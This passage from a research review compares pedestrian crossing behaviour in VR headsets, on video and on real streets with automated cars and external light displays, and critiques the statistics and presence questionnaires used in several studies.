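Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023) describe the street trials in more detail in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*. The computer drove, while a backup driver sat at the wheel, hidden behind the sun visor, and a supervisor sat in the back. Participants came in pairs, and while one crossed, the other rode in the front passenger seat. The researchers told the pedestrians about the backup driver, who would step in only to prevent imminent harm. Pedestrians therefore knew somebody could stop the car, which may be one reason they felt safer on the street.

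Izquierdo and colleagues report on 32 people and the comparison with VR covers 18, but neither paper explains how the two groups are related. If the 18 came from the 32, some of them had sat in the car while it braked for someone else before they crossed. Izquierdo and colleagues found no consistent difference between people who rode first and people who crossed first, but with 16 in each group they could have missed a modest difference.

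Martín Serrano and colleagues also do not state which setting participants experienced first. The order matters because confidence grew with experience: after the street trials, 24 of the 32 participants said they were more confident about meeting an automated vehicle, and only one was less confident. An earlier paper on the virtual trials, *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2023), presents them as a replication of the field experiments, which suggests that the street came first. In that case, participants began the VR trials with more confidence than they had at the start of the street trials, which would hide some of their extra caution in VR. If VR came first, unfamiliarity with the car could by itself have produced the caution.

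### What people did differently in the headset

Martín Serrano and colleagues report their comparisons as percentages of "certainty". The table converts these to p-values, each the probability of a difference at least this large, in this direction, if people behaved the same in both settings.

| In VR, compared with the street | Gentler braking, no light | Harder braking, no light | Gentler braking, light | Harder braking, light |
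|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car was closer when people decided to cross | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| People watched the car longer before deciding | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| People felt less safe | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Braking seemed more aggressive | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| People watched the car longer while crossing | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Without the light, people in the headset decided to cross when the car was closer. They also tended to watch it for longer first and to feel less safe, most clearly when the car braked gently. With the light on, these differences were smaller and no longer significant. The paper shows the distances and times only in charts and gives numbers only for the statistical tests, so it is hard to judge how large the differences were in metres or seconds.

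In all four conditions, people watched the car for longer after starting to cross in VR than on the street. The light shortened this time in VR when the car braked gently, but it did not remove the difference. Part of the difference may come from the equipment. The Quest 2 has no eye tracker, so the researchers probably estimated where people were looking from the headset's direction. A headset also cuts off the edges of vision, so wearers have to turn their heads to keep a car in sight when a sideways glance would be enough on the street.

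People also walked slightly more slowly in VR. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest that participants were curious about the virtual car and enjoyed watching it. That is possible, but people often walk more slowly in a headset even with no car, and the 3 m wide room and stuttering picture may also have slowed them.

### Why a closer car means a later decision

In the Munich experiment with a single car, people in the headset let the car come closer before they stepped back, which made them look bold. In Alcalá, people in the headset also let the car come closer, but there it was a sign of caution because the car was braking.

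The table compares a car that brakes gently, at 0.9 m/s², with one that keeps going at 30 km/h. The distance is to the stopping point for the braking car and to the pedestrian's path for the other.

| Distance | Braking car: speed | Braking car: time since braking began | Steady car: time until it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 26 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.6 s |
| 20 m | 22 km/h | 2.6 s | 2.4 s |
| 10 m | 15 km/h | 4.5 s | 1.2 s |
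| 5 m | 11 km/h | 5.9 s | 0.6 s |

A pedestrian who steps out when a car moving at constant speed is 5 m away will be hit, but one who steps out when a braking car is 5 m from its stopping point has watched it slow down for almost six seconds, and it will stop in another three. The longer a pedestrian waits to be sure that the car is stopping, the shorter the recorded distance will be.

Time to collision is even harder to interpret with a braking car. In the earlier paper on the virtual trials, it was longest when people entered the lane in front of a car that braked harder and showed no light. The researchers concluded that many people had waited until the car had almost stopped. Dividing the distance by a speed close to zero gives a very long time, so these times may not indicate a wide safety margin, as long times normally would. On the street, Izquierdo and colleagues found the longest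 times when the car braked gently and the light was on, and in those trials people entered the lane earliest.

The distances also depend on when the car starts to brake. A person who waits for the first sign of braking can decide when the car is almost 40 m away if it brakes more gently, but no more than about 20 m away if it brakes harder. A larger distance for gentler braking is therefore partly a result of the experiment's design.

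Slower decisions may account for part of the Munich result and would also explain the Alcalá result. Researchers therefore cannot tell from distance alone whether people in VR are bold or cautious. They also need to know what the car was doing.

### What 99.9 per cent certainty means

Martín Serrano and colleagues combined the measures in the first four rows of the table of p-values into one figure for each condition. Without the light, the certainty that people were more cautious in VR was 99.9 per cent when the car braked gently and 99.7 per cent when it braked harder. With the light on, it fell to 72.5 and 26.4 per cent respectively.

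They used Fisher's method, which takes the logarithm of each p-value, adds the logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If there is no real difference and the tests are independent, the result follows a known distribution, called chi-squared, with two degrees of freedom for each test. For harder braking without the light, the four p-values are 0.007, 0.116, 0.078 and 0.121. The calculation is

−2 × (ln 0.007 + ln 0.116 + ln 0.078 + ln 0.121) = 23.6

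With eight degrees of freedom, 23.6 corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.003. Subtracting this from 1 gives the published 99.7 per cent.

The four tests are not independent, because they come from the same people in the same trials. Two of them measure nearly the same thing, since someone who watches a braking car for longer before deciding will decide when it is closer. Fisher's method counts such overlapping evidence more than once. For example, entering a single p-value of 0.10 four times gives a combined p-value of 0.018 without any new evidence.

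A cruder method, multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, is valid however closely the measures are related. It gives 0.008 for gentle braking without the light and 0.028 for harder braking without it, but 0.48 and 0.90 with the light on. There is therefore still evidence that people behaved differently in VR without the light, but it is weaker than 99.7 or 99.9 per cent suggests. It would be weaker still if the team chose the direction of the tests, more caution in VR, after seeing the data.

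Even a correct p-value of 0.001 does not mean a 99.9 per cent chance of a real difference, because that chance also depends on how common real differences are. Suppose researchers make 100 comparisons between VR and the street, behaviour really differs in 10 of them, and their tests detect half of those. At the usual threshold of 0.05, they will find, on average, five real differences and 4.5 false ones. Almost half of their findings would be wrong, yet all of them would have a "certainty" above 95 per cent. The percentage also does not measure the size of a difference, which is what a designer needs.

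The low figures with the light on also do not show that people behaved alike in the two settings. The researchers did not test whether the gap between the settings changed when the light was on, which they would need to do to show that the light shrank it.

### Does VR exaggerate the benefit of the light?

The car's external light display seemed to help more in VR than on the street. When the car braked harder, people decided significantly earlier with the light in VR, but the light made no significant difference on the street. People also rated it as more helpful in VR, at least when the car braked gently (p = 0.05). Martín Serrano and colleagues conclude that people on the street relied mainly on how the car moved, whereas people in VR relied more on the light. A company that tested this display only in a headset might expect it to save time at every crossing, including those where the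 car brakes late.

The virtual light may have been easier to see. The team ran the street trials in bright sunshine, which makes coloured lights look faint, and a headset does not reproduce the glare. The researchers recommend dimming the virtual strip until it is as noticeable as the real one.

The other explanation is that the light had a larger effect in VR mainly because people did worse there without it. The picture stuttered in VR and some people did not hear the engine, so they had less to go on when they judged whether the car was stopping. They hesitated for longer, which left more hesitation for the light to remove. This would also explain why the two settings became more alike once the light was on. If this is right, the team would have to make the car's braking easier to see, since dimming the virtual strip would not solve the problem.

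Martín Serrano and colleagues also counted the strides people took in the four seconds around their decision to cross, and that count supports the opposite conclusion.

| Strides in four seconds | Gentler braking, no light | Gentler braking, light | Harder braking, no light | Harder braking, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 2.54 | 3.29 | 2.28 | 2.94 |
| VR | 2.22 | 2.53 | 2.28 | 2.72 |

When the car braked gently, the light added 0.75 strides on the street and 0.31 in VR. When it braked harder, the light added 0.66 on the street and 0.44 in VR. On this measure VR understated the benefit of the light, and the largest difference between the two settings came in a condition with the light on. The team measured strides with body sensors in VR, and on the street with software that located people's joints in video from the car. The difference in method might affect the totals, but it is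 less likely to affect how much the light changed them.

The analysis of walking rhythm gave a similar result. On the street, the main frequency of the ankles' movement rose from 0.73 to 0.98 cycles per second when the light was on, while in VR it stayed at 0.73 in all four conditions. The analysis measures frequency only in increments of 0.24 cycles per second, so the rise on the street is the smallest it could have detected.

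These measures may differ because they capture different stages of crossing. The light may help people in VR decide, but the headset and the small room still hold them back when they start to walk. If so, measuring only walking would underestimate the benefit of a display, and asking people how much it helped would overestimate it.

Questionnaires can overstate the benefit on a real street as well. I calculated average confidence that the car would stop, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the answers that Izquierdo and colleagues published. The light raised it from 5.3 to 6.2 when the car braked gently, and from 4.7 to 5.3 when it braked harder. Yet with the harder braking, people did not enter the lane any earlier and still waited for the car to slow down.

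The earlier comparison in Delft does not suggest that VR exaggerates the effect of a display either, since the WAIT and WALK text helped at least as much on the street as in animated VR. But participants there pressed a button and the display used words, so the two experiments may not conflict. Comparing how much earlier the light made each person decide on the street and in VR would test this most directly. The team could have done this if the same 18 people took part in both settings.

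### Hidden drivers, headsets and film

Martín Serrano and colleagues describe their work as the first to evaluate whether people behave realistically in VR when they meet automated vehicles, but Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler in Munich had published a similar comparison four years earlier, *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behavior* (2020). They showed people the same four manoeuvres in four ways: with a real car whose driver hid under a seat cover, in a VR headset, on video of the real car, and on video of the virtual car. They left out external displays because they wanted to compare how people interpret a car's driving.

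They made that choice because their review of earlier work had found clear benefits from displays in simulations and hardly any in studies with hidden drivers, much the same pattern that Tran, Dey and Tomitsch describe. In one of the hidden-driver studies, pedestrians did not realise that a cyan light bar on the car's roof was meant for them.

In each setting, participants stood at the roadside and pressed a button as soon as they thought they knew what the car would do. They then gave their prediction and said whether they would cross. The car approached at 28.5 km/h. In the two clear manoeuvres, it either started to brake 40 m away and stopped, or drove past at a steady speed. In the two ambiguous ones, it either braked only 15 m away and stopped sharply, or slowed to 13 km/h as if to stop and then accelerated past. The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong.

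| Manoeuvre | Hidden driver | Headset | Film of real car | Film of virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked early and stopped | 0 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Drove past at a steady speed | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Braked late and stopped | 77 | 30 | 62 | 64 |
| Slowed, then drove past | 71 | 41 | 32 | 28 |

People found the ambiguous manoeuvres harder to read in all four settings, so any one setting could have shown a designer that early braking is clearer than late braking. But error rates differed greatly between settings. Late braking misled about three people in ten in the headset and almost eight in ten in front of the real car, so a researcher using only the headset would have underestimated how often it misleads people.

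Hesitation may also explain this. The late-braking car held a steady speed for about 3.2 seconds after it was 40 m away, so anyone who pressed the button during that time answered before it braked. Among the people who read this manoeuvre correctly, none of those facing the real car had waited for it to stop, compared with nine out of 21 in the headset. People in VR made fewer mistakes partly because they took longer to answer, which made them look more perceptive. In Alcalá, taking longer made people in VR look more cautious.

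Fuest and colleagues also warn that VR underestimates the risk of a collision, but the evidence is weak. When the car slowed and then drove past, 14 of 62 answers given in front of the real car (23 per cent) and six of 37 given in the headset (16 per cent) came from people who misread the car and would have crossed. Chance could easily produce this difference, especially since the 62 answers came from only 31 people.

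The headset group also did the task by walking. When the car braked early, people pressed the button after a median of 4.5 seconds but started to cross only after 7.2 seconds, when the car had nearly stopped. The extra time helped them when the car slowed and then drove past. In that case, 41 per cent misread the car when they used the button, but only two of the 37 people walked out in front of it. Experiments with a button may therefore make ambiguous driving look more dangerous than it is, because people who have to walk across keep watching after forming an opinion. For safety reasons, nobody walked in front of the real car, so Fuest and colleagues could not check whether people there would have waited as long.

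The participants' ages also differed, averaging 41 for those who saw the real car and 27 for those who wore the headset. The virtual car made no sound, and its street looked more urban. The researchers do not compare the times directly, because the hidden driver could not repeat each manoeuvre exactly and timing did not start at the same point in all four settings. They acknowledge that they should have used equivalence tests, but say their samples were too small and the rating scales unsuitable.

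### Road tests and briefings in 2025 and 2026

Road trials of displays remain rare, so recent research does little to settle whether displays help as much on the road as in VR. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments, most of them in VR. One is a 2025 field experiment with text, symbols and lights, in which the car sometimes gave way and sometimes did not. Varying the car's behavior is an important addition to the Alcalá design, in which the car stopped in every trial where people could cross. When the car always stops, a display that makes people cross sooner looks purely beneficial, so testing whether people trust the display too much requires a car that sometimes drives on.

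VR remains a common choice for new studies. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in VR to test whether displays interfere with how pedestrians behave on multi-lane streets. On these streets, a person who looks at a green light on the nearest car may miss a second car in the next lane, a risk that neither the Alcalá nor the Delft experiment could show.

In *eHMI for All* (2026), a VR experiment with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, the researchers told pedestrians beforehand that one of the vehicles would stop for them. When the vehicles had a display, the researchers also explained that its strip of lights would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The Alcalá team similarly briefed people on the street, showing them the strip in all three states and explaining that green meant the car had detected something in its path and was acting accordingly.

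These briefings tell participants what the light means, which pedestrians will have to work out for themselves when they first meet such a car. The briefings probably make displays look more useful both in VR and on the street, so comparing briefed people in the two settings cannot reveal this error. Measuring a display's effect on people who know nothing about it would require trials without a briefing, which would be easier to run in VR than on a road. However, unbriefed people in a headset still know that the experiment is about crossing a street, and are likely to look for a meaning in any light on the car.

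## Presence and embodiment as measures of realism

Researchers who have no real street for comparison can still ask participants how real the simulation felt, usually through questions about presence or about embodiment, the feeling that a virtual body is one's own. High scores do not by themselves show that people behaved as they would on a road. Tran and Parker (2024), in *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, note that only four of the 31 headset experiments (13 per cent) in the 2021 review reported measuring presence.

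### Being there and believing it

Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, split presence into place illusion, the feeling of being in the place the equipment shows, and plausibility illusion, the feeling that the events there are really happening. In both cases the participant knows the illusion is false. A pedestrian could have a strong sense of standing at a kerb and still see the approaching car as a moving picture. The people who watched virtual cars drive through a real car park near Munich described something similar, saying that the place was real but the cars belonged to a virtual one.

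Slater and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Separate Reality* that place illusion arises when the picture and sound change with the person's movements as they would in the real world, for example when someone bends down and can see under a table. It breaks when someone looks closely at an object and sees pixels. In their account, plausibility depends on whether the virtual world reacts to the person, whether events in it concern them, and whether it meets the expectations of someone who knows such situations well.

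Those expectations can be very specific. Some visitors to a virtual bar, where a quarrel about football turned violent, objected that football fans would never drink in a bar with that decor. Doctors who saw virtual patients complained that they could not read the computer screen on their virtual desk. Almost every adult is an expert at crossing roads, so a car that never reacts to the pedestrian may seem wrong even if it is drawn well.

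By this account, 360-degree video should produce a weak place illusion, because the viewer cannot step into the scene. Yet participants in Delft gave the video almost the same presence score as the real street. Either viewers who stand still hardly notice the difference, or the presence questions do not measure it.

Slater argued that people respond realistically when they have both feelings. This claim concerns the kind of response, such as waiting for a virtual car to pass instead of walking through it, and does not imply that people will judge the car's arrival to within half a second. A pedestrian at a real kerb in thick fog is fully present, but will misjudge cars that would be easy to judge on a clear day. A coarse headset picture could similarly impair the judgement of someone who feels entirely present in the virtual street.

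### Questionnaires that barely recognise a real room

There are at least 15 presence questionnaires. One of the best known, by Slater, Usoh and Steed, covers the sense of "being there", whether the virtual world became the participants' reality for a time, and whether they remember it as images they saw or as somewhere they visited. Witmer and Singer's questionnaire covers things that might promote presence, but has no question about being there. The Igroup questionnaire has 14 items, including some on how involved people felt. Slater and colleagues object that involvement is separate from presence, because someone bored in a real place is still there.

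A simple way to check a presence questionnaire is to give it to people in a real place, as Usoh, Catena and colleagues did in *Using Presence Questionnaires in Reality* (2000). Ten people looked for a box in a real office, and ten others looked for it in a virtual copy. Both groups then completed Witmer and Singer's questionnaire and the one by Slater, Usoh and Steed. The real office scored only marginally higher on Slater, Usoh and Steed's questionnaire, and the two offices did not differ significantly on Witmer and Singer's. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the difference in presence between a real office and one rendered with the computer graphics of 2000 should have been large.

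The likely reason is that people choose their own standard of comparison. Someone in a headset may compare the virtual street with a video game and give it 6 out of 7. Someone on a real pavement has no obvious comparison, finds the question odd and may give the street 5. This would explain why the real street in Delft averaged only 4.8 out of 7. Scores can still be useful for comparing two versions of the same simulator if the same people try both and apply the same standard.

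Presence questionnaires can create the feeling they are meant to measure. To show this, Slater invented a quality called the colourfulness of a day and asked people how colourful the previous day had been. Their answers correlated with other things they reported about the day, although they had probably never thought of days in this way. Similarly, participants may never think about "being there" until a researcher asks.

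Another problem is that people usually complete the questionnaire after the whole session. A participant may forget the laboratory for most of a one-minute trial but see the picture stutter in the two seconds when the car is close. They may still give a high score, although those two seconds determine the crossing decision. Researchers can instead record breaks in presence, the moments when something reminds the participant of the real room. However, participants may forget to report a break, and detecting breaks from heart rate or skin response is also prone to error.

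Kukshinov, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread yet Unreliable*, add that many researchers treat presence questionnaires as standardised instruments although their reliability is uncertain. A reliable questionnaire gives similar scores when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers who reword questions or combine items from several sources cannot assume that the new questionnaire is as reliable as the originals.

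### Sixty-two people in a classroom

*Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Weng, Mukoya and colleagues, 2023) combined items in this way in a study at Carnegie Mellon University. The study used VR to collect data for software that predicts where pedestrians will walk, because recordings from real streets contain few jaywalkers and few close encounters with cars. In a large classroom, 62 people aged 18 to 37 wore an HTC Vive Pro 2 headset as they crossed a busy two-way street away from any crossing, walked along a road beside moving cars, and crossed at a junction with stop signs.

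Participants then answered 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.6 for the six questions on presence, 5.5 for the three on control over their movements, and 5.3 for the three on how similar the experience and their behaviour were to real life. The table shows shortened versions of the questions on presence and similarity.

| Question | 1 means | 7 means | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
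| Sense of "being there" | none | as in normal life | 5.9 |
| Memory of the place | images | somewhere visited | 5.3 |
| How real objects seemed | very fake | very real | 5.0 |
| More concerned with | the classroom | the virtual world | 6.2 |
| Memory of the vehicles | images | things interacted with | 5.9 |
| Often thought the vehicles could hit and injure them | very much so | not at all | 5.3 |
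| Movements the same as in real life | completely different | identical | 5.0 |
| Decisions the same as in real life | completely different | identical | 5.3 |
| Mental demand compared with a real street | less | more | 4.8 |

These scores have no reference point, because nobody in the classroom study answered the questions after crossing a real street. The question about memory of the place also appeared in the Delft experiment, where the real street scored 5.1. The virtual streets in the classroom scored slightly higher, which, taken literally, means they felt more like somewhere people had visited than a real street did.

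The published similarity score is 5.3, but the three averages in the last rows of the table give a mean of 5.0. The score also includes a question about mental demand, which does not measure similarity. Someone who found the virtual street exactly as demanding as a real one would answer 4, while someone who found it much harder would answer 7 and so raise the score. Reverse-scoring this question would lower the mean to 4.5, so it does not explain the published figure.

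The question about injury matters most for road safety, because people who do not believe that a car can hurt them have less reason to keep their distance. On the printed scale, an average of 5.3 means that most people did not often think the cars could injure them. But the researchers may have reversed the answers before averaging, so that a high number means a strong sense of danger, as it means strong presence in the other questions. The paper does not make this clear. The published presence score of 5.6 is the average of the six numbers in the table, so if the 5.3 still needs reversing, it becomes 2.7 and the presence score falls to 5.2.

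Participants' written comments fit either interpretation. Some said they felt threatened by the cars, while others said they took more risks because they were less afraid of a virtual car. Weng and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing the individual answers.

The comments also show the difference between Slater's two feelings. Some people stumbled trying to step up onto a virtual kerb on the flat classroom floor, which is good evidence of place illusion. Others found the cars unrealistic because they had no drivers, stuck rigidly to their paths and never gave way, which are failures of plausibility.

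Some participants said they hesitated more than they would on a real street, while others said they acted more urgently because they could not see cars at the edge of their vision. An average similarity score hides these opposite changes. People are also poor judges of how realistically they behave, as the answers in the car-park experiment near Munich showed.

### Telling real paths from virtual ones

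Weng and colleagues also asked whether outsiders could tell a virtual crossing from a real one. They flew a drone 25 m above a street near the university for an hour and filmed seven people jaywalking. They turned these crossings, and eight made in the headset, into short animations that showed the pedestrian as a red dot and the cars as blue rectangles. Each of 302 people saw three pairs of animations and chose the one in each pair that looked more real.

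In the 732 pairs that matched a real path with a VR path, raters chose the real one 64.5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 61 to 68 per cent, which excludes the 50 per cent expected if raters were guessing. The paper nevertheless describes the VR data as "mostly indistinguishable" from data collected in real life. Showing that would require an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, such as 45 to 55 per cent, and this result is well outside that range.

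The phrase is defensible in one limited sense. If raters recognised the real path in some pairs and guessed in the rest, they would need to recognise it in 29 per cent of pairs to be right 64.5 per cent of the time. But that 29 per cent may come from a few unusual crossings. Raters who always spotted two of the eight VR paths and guessed about the other six would be right 62.5 per cent of the time, which is close to the actual result.

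Seven real paths and eight VR paths make only 56 possible pairings, so raters together saw each pairing about 13 times. With more raters, we would know more precisely how people judge these 15 paths, but learn little about other pedestrians. The interval of 61 to 68 per cent therefore understates the true uncertainty.

The paper reports that raters chose VR paths as more real in 59 per cent of the pairs that included one, but its counts give 41 per cent. Each of the 906 pairs has one winner. Real paths won 547 times and computer-generated paths made of straight lines won 19 times, which leaves 340 wins for the VR paths in their 822 pairs. The paper seems to have swapped the VR paths' wins and losses.

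The straight-line paths served as a control. Raters preferred a real path to a straight one in 89 per cent of 84 pairs, and a VR path to a straight one in 89 per cent of 90 pairs. This supports the narrower conclusion that people in a headset move more like real pedestrians than a very simple computer program does. About one answer in ten was wrong even against these crude fakes. Some raters may have answered carelessly, which would make the real and VR paths look more alike than they were.

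Differences in traffic may have worked in the opposite direction. The real street had fewer cars and more irregular gaps, so jaywalkers could easily find a safe moment to cross. One rater explained that the "fake" pedestrians crossed dangerously close to the cars and sometimes stopped in the middle of the road. People might do the same on a real street with as much traffic as the virtual one. Filming a busier street, or using the traffic gaps from the drone film in VR, would have separated the effect of VR from that of traffic.

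Even a result of 50 per cent would not show that people time their crossings as they do on a road. Near Munich, people in the headset set off 0.4 seconds late, but a red dot that starts that late still looks like a person crossing a street. Raters can notice strange movement, but they cannot know when the same person would have set off in front of a real car.

### Questions about a virtual body

Questionnaires on embodiment grew out of the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen described in 1998. The participant's own hand is hidden behind a screen, and a rubber hand lies in view. When an experimenter strokes both with a brush at the same time, many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. People wearing a headset get a similar feeling when they look down and see a virtual body that moves as they do.

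Gonzalez-Franco and Peck (2018), in *Avatar Embodiment. Towards a Standardized Questionnaire*, reviewed more than 30 experiments and selected 25 statements. These cover whether the virtual body feels like one's own, whether one controls it, where it seems to be, what it looks like, what touch feels like, and how one reacts to events. For a crossing experiment, typical statements would be "I felt as if the virtual body was my body" and "I had the feeling that I might be harmed by the car". People rate each statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), which avoids the ambiguity of the Carnegie Mellon question about injury.

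Gonzalez-Franco and Peck also propose a total score, in which ownership, control and location count double. The total runs from −3 to +3, but the highest score a participant can reach depends on the experiment. A typical crossing simulator has no virtual mirror and nothing that touches the participant. If researchers leave out the statements about mirrors, touch and drifting towards a separate body, and count them as zero, the highest possible score is only 2.2. The simulator would then look less convincing than one with a mirror, even if participants felt the same in both.

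The 2018 questionnaire was an unvalidated proposal. Peck and Gonzalez-Franco (2021) followed it up with a validation study in *Avatar Embodiment. A Standardized Questionnaire*. That study suggested 16 statements in four groups, according to the HRI Scale Database (2024), a catalogue of rating scales. Roth and Latoschik (2020) developed a different questionnaire from three experiments with 196 people, described in *Construction of the Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire (VEQ)*. Researchers now have better tools than in 2018, but scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable.

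Peck and Gonzalez-Franco also mention a concern that the illusion may come from suggestion. People who read that they might feel the virtual body as their own may then feel it, or say that they do. Gonzalez-Franco and Peck had already warned that asking about reactions to a threat after each condition could reveal the purpose of an experiment. In a crossing study, someone just asked about being harmed by the car may be more careful in the next trial.

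A person watching 360-degree video sees no body, so most of these statements make no sense. The viewer also cannot judge their distance from the edge of the road by looking at their feet, as people at a real kerb can. Software could draw a virtual body over the film, but it would not stay in place relative to the street. If the viewer leaned forward by 20 cm, the filmed street would move forward with their head while the virtual feet stayed where they were, so the feet would seem to slide 20 cm back from the kerb.

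### Smaller gaps at the same level of presence

Maruhn and a student, Simon Hurst, tested whether having a virtual body changes how people cross a road. Twenty-nine people wearing an HTC Vive Pro crossed a virtual one-lane road where cars drove at 30 km/h. The gaps between the cars grew from 1 to 6 seconds, and participants crossed as soon as they thought a gap was long enough. Each person did this without a virtual body, with one that followed their feet, hips and hands, and with one that also copied their finger movements.

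People accepted significantly smaller gaps when they had a virtual body, but their sense of presence did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Finger tracking made the body feel more like their own but did not significantly change the gaps they accepted. Questionnaire scores therefore did not match changes in behaviour in either comparison, although with 29 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on presence in the first and on accepted gaps in the second.

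Because the gaps kept growing, anyone who hesitated ended up with a longer one. The virtual body may have helped people decide faster, for instance by showing them where their feet were. It may also have made them bolder, since many collided with virtual cars and the number of collisions did not differ significantly between conditions. People also accepted smaller gaps with practice, but Maruhn and Hurst randomised the order of the conditions to keep this from distorting the comparison.

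The experiment had no real road, so it cannot show which condition was closest to reality. The car-park experiment offers a hint, because people in the headset had a virtual body and still accepted fewer gaps than people facing real cars. If a body makes people accept smaller gaps, the difference between the headset and real cars would probably have been larger without one.

The missing body does not explain the results for film in Delft. Maruhn and Hurst's result suggests that people without a body should be more cautious, but viewers of the film still felt safe with the car closer than people did on the real street. However, pressing a button is a different task from walking, and the effect of a body may depend on the task.

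The finding matters for simulator design. Tran and Parker describe a simulator with several vehicles in which participants had no virtual body, partly because earlier research had found that a body does not increase presence. Leaving it out was reasonable if only presence matters, but if a body changes the gaps that people accept, its absence affects the results. Maruhn questions whether high presence scores should be the gold standard, and suggests that researchers might instead study how individual features of a simulator affect behaviour.

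Other comparisons don't show that presence predicts realistic crossing either. Children and young adults felt more present and took more risks in a headset than in a projection room, but their behavior was not compared with crossing a real road. In Delft, 360-degree video scored higher for presence than animated VR and better matched the point at which people stopped feeling safe on the real street. But with only two simulations, the rankings for presence and realism had an even chance of agreeing by accident.

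A direct test would have the same people cross in front of real and virtual cars, rate their presence in the simulator, and check whether those who felt more present behaved more alike in both settings. The published comparisons of real and virtual crossing do not seem to include such an analysis. It would need a large sample, because noise in both measures hides part of any relationship. The share of the variation in a measure that reflects true differences between people is its reliability, and the expected correlation is

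observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.5, the presence questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, and the difference between a person's real and virtual crossings has a reliability of 0.5, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.3. They would need almost 90 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 30 participants, as in Delft and in the experiment with a single approaching car near Munich, they would miss it about two times in three.

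## Fear, flinching and evasive movement

Some participants told Weng and colleagues that they feared virtual cars less than real ones. Fear matters most in near misses, which researchers can stage only in a simulator. A pedestrian who sees a car two seconds away reacts without time to compare gaps. How realistic that reaction is in a simulator depends on what researchers measure. People can report fear, show physical signs of it or move out of the way, and they can do any one of these without the others.

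### Feeling, arousal and movement

Reported fear is the fear people say they felt. Arousal is the body preparing for action, with a faster heartbeat and sweatier skin. Movement includes flinching, which is fast, involuntary and protective, and evasive actions such as running, freezing or stepping back. The table shows how researchers measure each reaction and roughly how soon it starts.

| Reaction | Usual measurement | Typical start |
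|---|---|---|
| Reported fear | Ratings or questionnaires | When the researcher asks, often after the trial |
| Skin conductance | Electrodes on the palm or wrist | 1 to 3 s after the event |
| Heart rate | Electrodes on the chest or a sensor on the wrist | Within a few seconds |
| Flinch | Muscle sensors or fast cameras | Less than 0.2 s after a sudden loud noise |
| Evasive action | Motion capture | 0.5 to 0.8 s after the danger appears |

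If a car travelling at 30 km/h appears from behind a van 17 m away, it reaches the pedestrian in about two seconds. The pedestrian might flinch at once and start to step back after half a second or more, but their skin conductance might not change until the car has passed. Skin conductance can therefore show that an encounter disturbed someone, but not why they moved.

Virtual reality can cause fear without danger. Daugherty, Jacksack and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, had students walk along a virtual plank about 80 storeys up while stepping on a real plank on the floor. Average anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose from 29 to 45 among men and from 34 to 54 among women. Heart rate and breathing also rose, but the people who reported the most fear were not the ones whose hearts sped up most. This analysis covered only nine men and 24 women.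 With 24 people, researchers would miss a moderate correlation of 0.4 about half the time, so reported fear and heart rate may still be linked.

The same mismatch can occur in real places. Daugherty and colleagues cite an outdoor experiment in which people on a dimly lit path reported no more fear of crime than people on a well-lit one, although their heart rates rose by 17 per cent. A simulator may therefore match the road on one of these measures but not on the other.

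### Skin conductance in virtual traffic

The largest study of arousal in people facing virtual cars comes from Toronto. Nazemi, Rababah and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring*, recruited 171 people to cross a virtual two-lane street with two-way traffic. The scenarios varied the weather, the traffic, the behaviour of other pedestrians and whether the cars were automated. Participants wore a headset and two electrodes on one palm. The sensors produced no usable data for 46 people, and each analysis covers only 75 to 122 participants.

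The researchers separated brief rises in skin conductance from its slowly changing background level. They rescaled each person's responses to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so 10 points is one standard deviation for that person. The table gives the main differences, with confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates and t-values.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
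|---|---|---|
| Waiting to cross, compared with the pavement | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Crossing the first lane, compared with the pavement | 7.5 | 6.2 to 8.9 |
| Crossing the second lane, compared with the pavement | 9.3 | 8.1 to 10.4 |
| Fear of an accident, compared with ordinary crossing | 14.9 | 2.7 to 27.2 |
| Virtual accident, compared with ordinary crossing | 3.4 | −8.5 to 15.3 |

People's skin responded more strongly on the road than on the pavement, and most strongly when an accident seemed likely. The paper's text gives the last two differences as about 22 and 20 points, which does not match its table. In the table, the response to a virtual collision did not differ significantly from the response to ordinary crossing.

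This is less surprising given that the screen went black just before impact to spare participants discomfort, which hid the event whose effect the researchers wanted to measure. Some people never saw the car and learned of the accident only from a message.

The "fear of an accident" result is also partly circular. Two analysts watched recordings of each trial and gave every detected skin response a cause, such as "crossing" or "fear of accident". The recordings showed the participant's skin conductance in the corner of the screen, so the analysts could see how large a response was while deciding whether it looked like fear. Because they labelled only skin responses, near misses that produced no response are missing from the data. Marking near misses from the cars' positions alone would have avoided both problems.

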